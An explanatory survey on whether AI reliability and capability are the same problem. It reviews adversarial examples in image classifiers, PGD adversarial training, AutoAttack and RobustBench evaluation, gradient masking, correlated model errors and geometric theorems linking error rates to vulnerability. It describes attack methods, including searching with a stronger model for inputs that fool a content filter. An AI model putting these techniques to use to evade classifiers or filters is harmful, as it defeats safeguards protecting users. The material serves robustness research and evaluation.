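# Whether making AI reliable and making it capable are the same problem: the evidence from adversarial robustness and classification accuracy

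## What accuracy, robustness and reliability mean, and how they are measured

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to cause errors. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, because there they can compare it with an older and simpler measure, accuracy, which is the share of ordinary pictures the program labels correctly. How the two measures move together bears on a wider dispute over whether making AI reliable and making it capable require the same advances, as some researchers hold. Image classifiers are the best-studied test of this same-problem claim, though a narrow one.

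### Image classifiers and their test data

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers giving the strength of red, green and blue at each pixel. It computes a score for every category on a fixed list, and its answer is the category with the highest score. Modern classifiers are neural networks, layered formulas with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer runs the network on pictures that people have labelled and calculates a loss for each one. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. The computer then calculates the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a little the other way. After many rounds, researchers test the network on pictures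 not used in training. The share it labels correctly is its clean accuracy, also called standard accuracy.

Most of the evidence comes from three collections of pictures. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, cat, frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, stored as 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-100 has the same format and number of images but 100 classes, so it has 500 training images per class instead of 5,000. ImageNet is far bigger, with 1,431,167 images in the 2012 edition of its yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that the organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and people labelled each by hand with one of 1,000 categories.

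Classifiers now do very well on ordinary pictures. The best clean accuracies that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected from public leaderboards are 99.50% on CIFAR-10, 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.00% on ImageNet.

### Adversarial examples

A deep network with high accuracy of this kind can still misclassify a picture after a change too small for a person to notice, as Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that a network classified correctly and used an optimisation program to search for the smallest change that would make it output a different label. They succeeded on every picture they tried. In one set of images, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich, although to a person the pictures looked just like the originals. They named such inputs adversarial examples.

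Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than changes chosen to fool it. On handwritten digits, chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Many of the images altered to fool one network also fooled others, including some trained on entirely different images. Security researchers had been attacking other kinds of learning system for years by then; Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017) cites a 2007 workshop on the subject.

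*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simple explanation for why small changes to an input can greatly change a model's output. A linear model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an adversary shifts every value by ε in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, the total moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an ε of about 0.03 moves the total by nearly 100m, although no single value changes by more than about 3% of its range. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and typically move the total by less than 2m if the weights are of similar size. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

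### Threat models and budgets

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the adversary may change, by how much, and what it knows about the model being attacked. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) makes the pessimistic assumption that the adversary has the complete model (a "white-box" attack). In a "black-box" attack, the adversary can only submit images and see the results.

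The limit on the size of the change is the perturbation budget, written ε, and it depends on how one measures distance. Two measures dominate:

- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single colour value, however many values change.
- The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add up the squares, take the root.

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the standard one for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, lets the adversary change every colour value in an image by up to 8 levels. A red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. For ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255, or 4 levels. The standard ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is enough to change one colour value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by about 2.3 levels each.

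Researchers keep perturbation budgets small so that the correct label stays the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an adversary who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey, leaving it with no correct label.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. The attack success rate counts only the images the classifier labeled correctly before the attack, and is the share of those that the adversary can make it mislabel.

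Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 600 of them stay correct under attack. Its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy 60%. The attack has succeeded on 350 of 950 images, about 37%. The 50 images that were wrong from the start count against robust accuracy too, because a change of zero lies within every budget. So robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and the three quantities fit together exactly:

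robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

A second classifier with a clean accuracy of 99% and the same attack success rate would have a robust accuracy of about 62.5%. It would score higher than the first even though it resists attacks no better. Some of the agreement between clean and robust accuracy across models must therefore be arithmetic, because a model's robust accuracy depends partly on its clean accuracy.

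The documentation for RobustBench's software includes a small real example. A model labels 46 of 50 images correctly, a clean accuracy of 92%. Under a simple attack, its robust accuracy is 58%. A better attack makes the same model mislabel 19 of the 46, which lowers its measured robust accuracy to 54% (27 of 50).

### Training against an adversary

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares the two training goals. Here x is a picture, y is its label, θ is the parameters, L is the loss, and E is the average over the pictures the classifier will be given. The set Δ contains the changes δ that the threat model allows.

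Ordinary training: choose θ to minimise E[ L(x, y; θ) ]

Adversarial training: choose θ to minimise E[ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with the maximum over all δ in Δ

The two lines differ only in the maximum. The first measures average-case performance, or how a system does on typical inputs. The second adds worst-case performance by using the input the system does worst on within a small region around each picture, but it still averages over the pictures.

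Adversarial training approximates the second goal by alternating between attacking the model and updating it to resist the attack. In the version that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the program takes a batch of training pictures and shifts each to a random point within the budget of 8 levels. Holding the parameters fixed, it then repeats the same procedure seven times. It computes how the loss would respond to each colour value, moves every value 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls any value more than 8 levels from the original back to that limit. This attack is called projected gradient descent (PGD). The program then updates the parameters as in ordinary training, but using the altered pictures with their original labels. For the next batch, it computes a new attack against the updated parameters.

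It is not obvious that this lowers the worst-case loss, since the worst change shifts whenever the parameters do. Danskin's theorem shows that, for a smooth loss, the gradient at the worst change is also the gradient of the maximum. Real networks are not smooth everywhere and seven steps only approximate the maximum, so Mądry and his co-authors relied on observation instead, and saw the loss on attacked pictures fall steadily. An earlier form of the method, from Goodfellow and his co-authors, used a single-step attack. Mądry's team found that, with large budgets, networks trained this way learned to withstand that attack but had no resistance to PGD.

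The procedure is expensive, with seven extra gradient computations for every update, and it usually costs some clean accuracy as well.

### Why AutoAttack became the standard test

Nobody can compute the robust accuracy of a large network exactly. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no efficient method is known. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. An attack can miss a harmful change, so this count is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack can make a network seem more robust than it is. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps and 45.8% against PGD with twenty. Other methods can prove a lower bound, but it is often well below the true figure.

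For several years this made published results hard to trust. One cause was gradient masking, where a defence disrupts the gradients that attacks rely on without removing the weakness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a network whose scores were so large that the gradient of its cross-entropy loss rounded to zero almost everywhere. An attack using this loss only reduced the network's accuracy from 81.30% to 79.67%. Dividing all the scores by a constant made such attacks work again without changing any of the network's answers, and its robust accuracy turned out to be about 40%.

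Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are forms of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of score differences that stays the same when the scores are rescaled. The third attack searches for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients, so masking them cannot stop it. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

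Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a bundle of attacks, on 49 published models, excluding defences with a random component. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

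RobustBench is a public leaderboard built around this test. Croce and colleagues bar models that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because these features tend to defeat standard attacks without making a model more robust. They also flag any model on which Square Attack brings the score more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks reached, since that suggests masking. They added the flag after a model with a reported score of 52.4% fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack, and then to 7.4% when they restarted the random search 30 times.

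In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 entry on the RobustBench leaderboard had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. A normally trained network, listed for comparison, had 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy. The second-place entry had 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack alone, which would have put it first, but an attack tailored to it reduced this to 73.10%. The standard AutoAttack figures can therefore overstate robustness by a couple of points. On CIFAR-100 the best entry had 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

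### Robustness as one part of reliability

Reliability is a much broader notion. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites the definition of the US standards institute NIST, the ability of an item "to perform as required, without failure" for a given time and under given conditions. To turn this into something measurable, a Stanford team whose work CSET funded used five quantities:

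- accuracy on data like the training data
- accuracy on shifted data, such as scans from another hospital's machine
- the ability to recognise inputs unlike anything in training
- calibration, meaning that of the cases to which a model gives a 1% chance, about 1% turn out to be positive
- adversarial robustness

One could add consistency, which means giving the same answer when a question is asked in a slightly different form, and performance on rare inputs. Clean accuracy barely reflects performance on rare inputs. If a kind of picture appears once in 10,000, the CIFAR-10 test set would contain about one example, and a classifier that always failed on it would lose only about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

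Adversarial robustness is unusual in this list because it has a precise definition, which is why so much of the evidence concerns it. However, in *Robust ML*, a set of slides for NIST, Mądry names the lack of a proper specification as the overarching difficulty, and gives the ℓp budget (the family that includes ℓ∞ and ℓ2) as an example. No cap on pixel changes describes how a real object can change in lighting, weather or colour, so a classifier could score 100% on RobustBench and still misclassify objects in fog.

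The different parts of reliability do not consistently improve together. When Croce and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 models in their collection, those with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on shifted data. But most models trained against ℓ∞ attacks were badly underconfident, with an average calibration error of 21% before correction, against 4% for an ordinary model, and they were worse at recognising unfamiliar images. The Stanford team tested more than 500 models on animal photographs, medical images and satellite pictures, and found that almost every change to training improved one measure and did little for the rest. The main exception was pre-training, where a model first learns from a large body of loosely related data. It raised the team's combined reliability score by over 10%, mostly through better robustness, but slightly lowered accuracy on familiar data. Developers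 also use pre-training to build large language models, so in this case a method that makes systems more capable also made them more reliable.

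## The argument that full reliability would require general capability

John Maxwell (2019) directly made the claim that reliability and capability are the same problem in *The Goodhart Game*, published on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. He argued that a model with any classification error is vulnerable in theory, because an adversary can search for the inputs it gets wrong. Removing every adversarial example would mean removing every error, which he called "essentially equivalent to getting 100% accuracy on every problem". He added that doing this in a fully satisfactory way "looks a bit like solving AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can.

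Maxwell hedged the last step and gave it only one sentence. Most of the argument rests on the premise that an attacker can exploit any error, which he took from a critique of the field by researchers at Google and Princeton.

### Attackers who ignore the perturbation budget

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that research on defences had little connection to security. They found more than fifty papers with much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random picture and may alter it only within a small ℓp budget. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the video as much as the audience will tolerate. A spammer writes the message from scratch, and a thief with a stolen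 phone can show its camera anything. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

They therefore used a broad definition, taken from Goodfellow and others, in which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker designs to make a model err, whether or not it resembles some original picture. In the crudest attack, which they call the test set attack, the attacker alters nothing and just hopes that the model will get an ordinary picture wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to this, since all of them had some clean error, meaning error on unaltered pictures. The many defences that increased clean error were more vulnerable than an undefended model. They described the errors an adversary finds as "still just errors", and from the test set attack they drew the principle that Maxwell relies on, which is that in many problem settings, if a model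 has any test error, adversarial examples exist for a sufficiently powerful attacker.

Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with part of this in a subsection he wrote himself. He argued that for security, the total volume of errors matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. His example was the single-step attack he had helped to invent. The altered pictures it produces take up zero volume in the space of all possible pictures, so random sampling would never find one, yet an attacker can produce them at will against most undefended networks. A model's error rate could therefore fall a long way without the model becoming much harder to attack.

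Goodfellow also suggested choosing between models based on how often one expects attackers to be present. In one comparison, a defence called adversarial logit pairing reduced clean accuracy and was the better choice only if attackers would be present at least 7.1% of the time.

### One model searching for another's mistakes

Maxwell illustrated his premise with two models. The defender's model is 99% accurate. The attacker has a copy of it, along with another model that is 99.9% accurate and whose errors are independent of the first. The attacker runs both on many inputs and keeps those on which they disagree. If there are only two possible labels, a disagreement means that exactly one model is wrong. Out of 10,000 inputs, the expected numbers are:

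| | Attacker's model right | Attacker's model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's model right | 9,890.1 | 9.9 |
| Defender's model wrong | 99.9 | 0.1 |

The models disagree on 109.8 inputs, and the defender's model is wrong on 99.9 of them (91%).

The attacker could also find errors by submitting inputs at random, at a rate of one in a hundred. The better model lets the attacker recognise errors in advance without knowing the right answers. This matters if the attacker gets only one try, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban a user the first time they try to upload a prohibited picture. Against a 99% accurate filter, a random first attempt has a 1% chance of success, while an attacker who can search privately with Maxwell's method would have a 91% chance.

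Researchers have run such searches for other purposes. In *I Am Going MAD*, Wang (2020) compared eleven ImageNet classifiers by searching many unlabelled images for those on which two classifiers gave the most distant labels. People then labelled only those images. *DiG-IN* (2023) describes a method that generates images to make two classifiers disagree as much as possible. Both classifiers were wrong about one of these images because it showed no object from any ImageNet category.

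That result suggests a limit on Maxwell's ratio. The 99% and 99.9% figures and the ratio of 10 in 11 all apply to inputs drawn from some ordinary source. On the strange inputs that a wider search finds, the attacker's model may no longer be the better one.

### What correlated errors change

Real models do not err independently. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, whereas independent errors would have given 62%. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) used the same 66 models to measure how often the less accurate model in a pair is right when the more accurate one is wrong. This happened on fewer than 9% of images for every pair, and on fewer than 5% for 76% of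 pairs.

This quantity shows what correlation does to Maxwell's search. Call it d, and call the gap in accuracy between the two models g. The weaker model must then be wrong where the stronger is right on a share d + g of inputs, since otherwise their accuracies would not differ by g. With two labels, the share of disagreements in which the weaker model is at fault is

(d + g) / (2d + g)

In Maxwell's example, g is 0.009, and d is 0.00099 if the errors are independent. As the errors become more positively correlated, d shrinks towards zero and the fraction rises from about 10/11 towards 1. If the two models share no errors, d is 0.001 and the fraction is exactly 10/11. The fraction for the search therefore cannot fall below 10/11, and Maxwell did not need to assume independence. His stronger model makes so few errors that it must be right on at least nine-tenths of the inputs the weaker one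 gets wrong.

Correlated errors make comparing two models less effective at exposing mistakes, especially when the models are less accurate and closer in accuracy. If one model is 70% accurate, the other is 80% accurate, and their errors are independent, the stronger model is right on 80% of the pictures that the weaker one gets wrong. This falls to 50% if d, the share of all pictures that only the weaker model gets right, is 5%, in line with what Mania and Sra measured. Both models get the other half wrong, and comparing them can expose these errors only if they choose different wrong labels.

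*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. The more accurate the two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when the models came from different companies. Maxwell's method therefore works best on a mediocre model. No better model exists to search for the best model's errors, and comparing it with its rivals will miss many of the errors they share.

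### Errors anywhere and errors nearby

A commenter called Gurkenglas objected under Maxwell's essay that the argument proves too much. A cat detector might also label close-ups of the sun as cats. A perfect detector would label them differently, so Maxwell's search would count these close-ups as successful attacks. But Gurkenglas wrote that they are not adversarial examples, because they are far from any picture an attacker would be likely to start from.

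Maxwell answered that he was using the broad definition, under which an adversarial example is any input an adversary can deliberately use to make the classifier err. A close-up of the sun that the detector calls a cat would count if an attacker could find it. His answer is consistent, and Gilmer and colleagues use nearly the same definition, but it makes his conclusion close to a restatement of the definition, because if every error that someone could find counts as an adversarial example, having no adversarial examples is the same as having no errors.

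Only one direction of the equivalence holds under the narrower definition used by leaderboards such as RobustBench, where the attacker may change a given picture only slightly. A classifier with 100% robust accuracy must have 100% clean accuracy, since robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. But a classifier could label every test picture correctly and still fail on slightly altered copies of all of them. A 1% error rate also doesn't mean that there is an error within 8 colour levels of any particular picture of a cat. Whether there is one depends on the geometry of the regions where the classifier errs, for which theorems exist in some special cases.

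### Systems that may decline to answer

A classifier that is allowed to abstain can avoid giving wrong answers without being 100% accurate, as long as it can recognise the inputs it would get wrong. Suppose the 99%-accurate model abstains on the 5% of inputs where it is least confident, and these include nine-tenths of its errors. Its error rate on the rest falls to about 0.1%, even though it is no better at the task.

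Maxwell proposed replacing adversarial examples with a test in which a program can decline to act. Some alignment researchers liken adversarial examples to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Maxwell thought the likeness weak, because in the Goodhart case the AI itself, rather than an adversary, selects the input, and does so to maximise something. In his game, a program receives sample values of an unknown function and guesses where the function is highest. Most of the function's values are negative, just as most random actions by a powerful AI would be bad for people, and declining to act scores zero. This rewards the program for acting only when it has found something that is very likely to be acceptable. He thought this problem reduces less directly to solving general intelligence than adversarial examples do.

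A program that always abstains never errs, so the claim that reliability and capability are the same problem is only interesting for systems that have to remain useful. The rule for deciding when to abstain also makes errors, and an attacker can search for inputs on which the model is both wrong and confident.

One such rule is to run two models and answer only when they agree. With Maxwell's pair, the defender would decline about 1.1% of inputs and give a wrong answer on one in 100,000, assuming the models' errors are independent. If the weaker model instead fails on every input that the stronger one fails on, they will agree on a wrong answer for one input in 1,000, which is no better than using the stronger model alone. Correlation can therefore raise the defender's error rate by a factor of 100, though it hardly affects the attacker in this example.

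Engineers can also build a safe system around a classifier that sometimes fails. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a self-driving car has to cope with intersections where the stop sign has blown over or never existed, even if its sign detector is 100% accurate. A car that can do this can also tolerate an imperfect detector. It is less clear whether this counts against the claim that reliability and capability are the same problem, because judging the traffic without relying on a sign is also a capability.

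### Three versions of the claim

Someone who says that reliability and capability are the same problem may mean any of three things:

1. The limit version: a perfectly reliable system and a perfectly capable one would be the same system.
2. The progress version: in practice, advances in one bring advances in the other.
3. The no-conflict version: improving one never makes the other worse.

Maxwell argued for the limit version. It is nearly true by definition if reliability means making no errors on any problem, but that depends heavily on the words "any problem". A pocket calculator adds numbers very reliably and is not on the way to general intelligence. Reliability on one task requires general capability only if the task is so open-ended that doing it without error takes a general understanding of the world. Recognising any object in any circumstances may be such a task, but Maxwell gives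 no argument that it is.

Perfect accuracy also requires every question to have a right answer, and the standard test data don't meet that requirement. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) cites an estimate that about 6% of ImageNet's validation images have label errors. A classifier would have to reproduce those errors to score 100% against the original labels. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) examines the remaining mistakes of two very accurate ImageNet models. When a large, accurate model gave a label that no other model had given, it was a correct additional label almost half of the time.

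Even if full reliability would require general capability, we can infer little from that about how the two are related in systems that are far from perfect. The ordinary network listed on RobustBench has about one percentage point more clean accuracy than the most robust CIFAR-10 entry, but it has no robustness.

The progress version matters most to people deciding what to work on, and only evidence can settle it. Its two directions need separate evidence, because more capable systems might become more reliable as a side effect even if work on reliability did nothing for capability.

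A single clear case of conflict would refute the no-conflict version, and Gilmer and colleagues had already listed eleven defence papers whose methods increased clean error. Such a case would not refute the progress version, because a later advance could still raise both kinds of accuracy at once. Even if the no-conflict version were true, it would not establish the progress version, because two properties that never interfere with each other may be unrelated.

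### How fast errors fall with computing power

One argument about the progress version suggests that ability could get far ahead of reliability. It comes from a commenter on Karnofsky (2023), *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, a post on how to avoid a catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals. The commenter compared two ways of using more computation to improve reliability.

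Some algorithms make random choices as they run, and give the right answer to any input with a probability of at least two-thirds. If someone runs such an algorithm k times and takes the majority answer, the chance of error falls exponentially with k. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, guarantees that

error ≤ exp(−k/18)

Similar reasoning applies to error-correcting codes for noisy communication. It helps explain how engineers in several fields affordably reach "five nines", or 99.999% reliability.

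When developers spend k times more computation on a larger neural network, by contrast, the error falls only as a power of k:

error ∝ k^(−α)

The commenter noted that the exponent α is smaller than one. The table below uses α = 0.5 for illustration and an initial network error rate of 1%.

| Error rate | Runs of the randomised algorithm | Computation for the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83 | 1× |
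| 0.1% | 125 | 100× |
| 0.01% | 166 | 10,000× |

For each tenfold cut in error, the algorithm needs about 42 more runs, while the network needs 100 times the resources, or 10,000 times if α is 0.25. The commenter concluded that, at least with the methods of the time, AI systems would do things 10 or 100 times more impressive before they became 99.9% reliable at what they could already do. If that is right, general capability could arrive well before full reliability, even if full reliability requires general capability.

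Taking a majority vote over many runs of a neural network gives the exponential guarantee only if each run is more likely to be right than wrong on every input and the errors of different runs are independent. An ordinary image classifier gives the same answer every time for a given image, so repeating it does not improve its accuracy. A language model can vary its answers, but if it is right only 40% of the time on some yes-or-no question, voting makes it less accurate, and the majority of 101 independent answers would be right only about 2% of the time.

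Studies of language models show how much these conditions matter. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines questions that require a rough numerical estimate. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's average answer, so pooling them removes the scatter but not the error in the average, which was often off. The errors in different models' averages correlated at 0.83 across questions, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme cases, so pooling several models would not remove that error either.

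*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a vote among 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The reply in the discussion under Karnofsky's post was that people are not very reliable either, but achieve high reliability by putting more effort into important, uncertain decisions, consulting one another, and setting up procedures to catch mistakes. AI systems might learn to judge when their reasoning is shaky and check it from several angles. They could then be highly reliable in effect even if their unaided answers remained error-prone. The commenter agreed that adjusting effort in this way was a likely path, but knew of no method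 by which the extra effort would grow only logarithmically with the desired reliability, as it does for the randomised algorithm.

The human arrangement also depends on colleagues making different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three language models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77 on forecasting questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A second model of this kind is a much weaker check on the first than a second person would be. One of the three models, GPT-4o, is now old, but the errors of newer models will not necessarily be less correlated, since Kim and colleagues found the most overlap among the most accurate models.

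## Theorems that tie vulnerability to the error rate

For some idealised data, researchers have proved that every classifier with a 1% error rate misclassifies some point close to almost every input. If photographs resembled that data, a classifier would have to be very accurate to be robust, and the claim that progress on reliability and progress on capability go together would be true partly for geometric reasons.

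### Two spheres in many dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved the best-known theorem of this kind in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, which first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*. Their data are points in n-dimensional space, half on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. Checking whether the point's distance from the centre exceeds 1.15 classifies every point correctly.

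Suppose a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, and let d be the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest mislabelled one. When n is large, the theorem gives approximately

d ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the average at which the top share μ of a bell curve begins. It is 2.33 when μ is 1%. If the error rate stays fixed while the number of dimensions, n, grows, the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

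The first step of the proof is a 1977 result that, of all error regions of a given size, the one furthest on average from the rest of the sphere is a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off. The second step is to calculate where the cap begins. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface begins at a height of 0.98, close to the pole. In n dimensions, the squares of a point's n coordinates must add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically only about 1/√n. With 500 dimensions that is 0.045, and the 1% cap begins at a height of just 0.10. Nearly all of the surface lies in a thin band around the equator, and the cap reaches down almost to that band. A random point is therefore about 0.10 from the cap on average, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. This is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency in many high-dimensional spaces for almost everything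 to lie close to any region that isn't tiny.

Gilmer and his co-authors then trained networks on the spheres. One network, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, made no errors on 20 million new ones. They attacked it by moving each point along its sphere, so every altered input was still a valid data point with the same correct label. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere was 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, they found no errors using the same attack.

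They also trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Whenever a network's error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance from a data point to the nearest error was close to the maximum that the theorem allows. This held even for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. On this data, therefore, only a lower error rate could have moved the errors much further away.

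The smallest design can be very accurate even when its solution is mostly wrong. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 numbers, and the network is perfect only if all of them lie between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it learned 500 correct values. When trained on a million points, it got most of the values wrong but still made no errors on 20 million test points, because the wrong values average out on a typical input. The researchers also started this network from a perfect solution and continued training it. Its average loss on test data fell, but its worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors. Training for average-case performance can therefore move a network away from perfect accuracy and perfect robustness, even where the first would guarantee the second.

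*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives a partial result in the opposite direction by describing a way to turn a highly accurate classifier into one with guaranteed robustness. On the two spheres, however, the guaranteed distance can fall well short of the best possible.

### Errors in noisy pictures

Photographs don't lie on spheres, but the noisy copies of a single photograph nearly do. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from a picture that a network labels correctly and added random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. They assumed that the correct label stays the same. If the network mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, and the boundary of the error region is flat, then the nearest error to the original picture is at a distance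 of

σ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

The number of dimensions, n, does not appear in the formula because only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can move a picture across it. That part has standard deviation σ however many colour values the picture has, while the total length of the noise is about σ√n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The square root of that is 388, so noise with a σ of 0.1 has a length of about 39. If the network gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is about 0.23 away (0.1 × 2.33), roughly 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. A change of that length, spread evenly over the image, alters each colour value by 0.0006, about a sixth of one colour level. With the same σ and error rate, noise on the smaller CIFAR-10 images has a length of 5.5, and the nearest error is still about 0.23 away.

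Ford and colleagues tested this formula on real networks, using test pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They found how much noise made a network mislabel 1% of the noisy copies of a picture, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, its distance was fairly close to the prediction. In one ImageNet example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a picture "miniature poodle" at a σ of 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, an attack found an error at only 0.024, where the label was "indri", a kind of lemur. The distance to one particular wrong label can therefore be much greater than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

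Adversarially trained networks fit the formula less well. On CIFAR-10, the errors of one such network tended to be further from the input than the formula predicts. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, adversarial training made a network more resistant to small changes but no more accurate on noisy images.

The error rate in this formula is the rate on noisy pictures, which can be high even when clean accuracy is high. Ford et al. mainly established a link between robustness to noise and robustness to adversarial examples. They note that this link is compatible with adversarial training lowering clean accuracy. Adversarial training doesn't always improve robustness to other kinds of damage either. Under the most severe change in contrast, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55% accurate, while an ordinary one was about 86% accurate.

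### Many small spots or a few large ones

In a 2018 online discussion, one participant noted that if vulnerability and test error were the same problem, work on ordinary accuracy would make AI safer and work on adversarial examples would make it more capable. The participant doubted that they were the same, because the same amount of error can be distributed in different ways. If the possible inputs are a white sheet with red dots where the classifier is wrong, the error rate is the chance that a dart lands on red, and robustness depends on how far a dart that lands on white is from the nearest red. Many tiny scattered dots leave almost no white point far from red, while a few big dots with the same total area leave much of the white far from red.

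On a real sheet, the distance from a white point to the nearest red depends heavily on how the red is arranged. If 1% of a sheet one metre square is coloured red in a single dot in the middle, the average white point is 33 cm from the dot. If the same area is split into 10,000 evenly spaced dots, the average distance to the nearest dot is about 3 mm.

The participant added that a sheet may be a misleading guide to high-dimensional spaces, and it is misleading for the spheres. The theorem already assumes that the errors form one big cap, which is the most favourable shape because breaking it up can only bring errors closer. Even then, the average distance to the nearest error in 500 dimensions is only 0.10.

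The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem about bell-curve noise, gives a similar guarantee for noisy pictures. Whatever the shape of the error region, at least half of the noisy copies of a picture lie within σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and μ is the error rate on the noisy copies. But the original picture could still have no errors nearby. The objection therefore stands for clean photographs unless they are spread out in the way the theorems require.

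### Measuring whether photographs are concentrated

In a first check on MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a region containing 1% of the digits that was as far as possible from the rest, and found one at an average distance of 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but an average distance of about 5.0. Attacks can miss the closest error, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower. Even so, the measured distance was nearly four times as large without any fall in the error rate. The sphere theorem would have ruled this out for networks already near the theorem's limit.

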